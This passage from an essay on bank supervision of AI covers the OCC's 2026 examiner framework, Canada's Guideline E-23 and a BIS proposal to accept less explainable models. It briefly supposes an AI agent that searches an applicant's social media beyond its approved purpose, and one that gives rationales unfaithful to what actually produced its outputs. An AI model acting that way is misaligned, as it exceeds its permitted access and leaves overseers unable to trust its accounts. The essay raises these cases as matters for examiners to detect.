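The OCC then filled part of the gap itself in November 2026, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework that examiners can use to evaluate generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, and here it includes ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the possible consequences of a system's failure, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight than to its sophistication. An agent that follows simple rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts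 internal documents.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. Calder Joinery's agent would probably belong in the second, because an officer makes the decision. If officers always agreed with the agent, an examiner might reasonably treat it as more autonomous than the bank does. The framework warns against human roles that amount to "a nominal click", and Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can show whether oversight was effective.

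One of the framework's risk factors is explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for duties such as adverse action notices. An examiner could apply that test too generously, because a structured justification attaches a rationale to every output, even when something else produced the output. A rationale is sufficient for a notice under Regulation B only if it is accurate, and linking it to the output in a database doesn't make it accurate.

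Other parts of the framework don't depend on a faithful explanation. The OCC may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the bank had approved the agent to read only submitted documents and it also searched the owner's social media, an auditor could find the search in the log, whatever reasons the agent gave. The framework also covers keeping enough records to reconstruct significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

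Under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough for systems whose output varies, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A bank could validate an agent over repeated runs before deploying it and after each update.

None of this is binding. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations, but that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a formal criticism called a "matter requiring attention" only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets certain criteria for financial risk, as Crowell & Moring explain. A poor log alone might not justify a formal criticism of Calder Joinery's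 bank. An inaccurate notice could be a violation, but the examiner may need a good log and further tests to prove it.

### Rules in other countries

Canada takes a broader approach than the US. Its banking supervisor, OSFI, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI methods, so a bank can't exclude its language model just because the technology is new. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, validators were expected under an earlier draft to make sure that the people concerned could understand the model.

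Such rules are hardest to apply when another company supplies the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used because other companies had supplied the models. Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand a supplier's model. Japan's principles allow a bank to validate the model with the best information available if it has to. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a bank must not consider the model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.

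The Emirati standard, read literally, would rule out most uses of a closed language model, because even its developer can't fully explain the output. The Japanese approach is more practical, but its effectiveness depends on how much a bank does with the information it can get. Counterfactual tests don't require access to the model's internals, so renting a model isn't a good reason for a bank to skip them.

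### Should supervisors accept models that are harder to explain?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, argue that supervisors may sometimes have to accept less explanation in return for better performance. Existing guidance expects banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff assess it, and complex models can't fully meet these expectations. These models also tend to get a high risk rating because they are hard to explain, which makes the requirements stricter. If supervisors ban complex models, banks may lose tools that would help them manage risk and serve customers better.

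The paper therefore proposes a limited exemption. A bank could use a complex model that doesn't fully meet the standard for explainability if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be small, and the bank would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, output monitoring, human oversight and a way to stop the model quickly. Where models determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict them to certain types of risk or limit how far they can lower the requirement.

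This argument is reasonable for fraud detection, where a bank soon learns about many of its mistakes and a missed fraud can be costly. It is weaker for loan decisions, because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has trouble showing that a complex model refuses the right people. Complex models may not perform better, either. The paper acknowledges the view of OSFI and the Global Risk Institute that they aren't always more accurate. In the LendingClub test by AlMarri and colleagues, a conventional model beat all three language models, although those were small and are now old.

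The proposed safeguards also miss some errors that an explanation is supposed to reveal. An agent that always refuses applicants from one ZIP code will pass a stability test. Human oversight didn't reliably correct discrimination in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, even though the participants knew about the bias. Monitoring could help if the bank compared refusal rates between groups, but Calder Joinery's owner still wouldn't learn from it why the bank refused the loan.

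The paper acknowledges the last problem. It calls for stricter standards for decisions that banks have to explain to customers, and warns that an appealing explanation from a language model doesn't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. Its proposed exemption would relax supervisors' expectations, but it couldn't release a US lender from Regulation B. If a bank can't find out the principal reasons for its agent's refusals, better predictions won't make its notices accurate. It would need to base those decisions on something it can explain.
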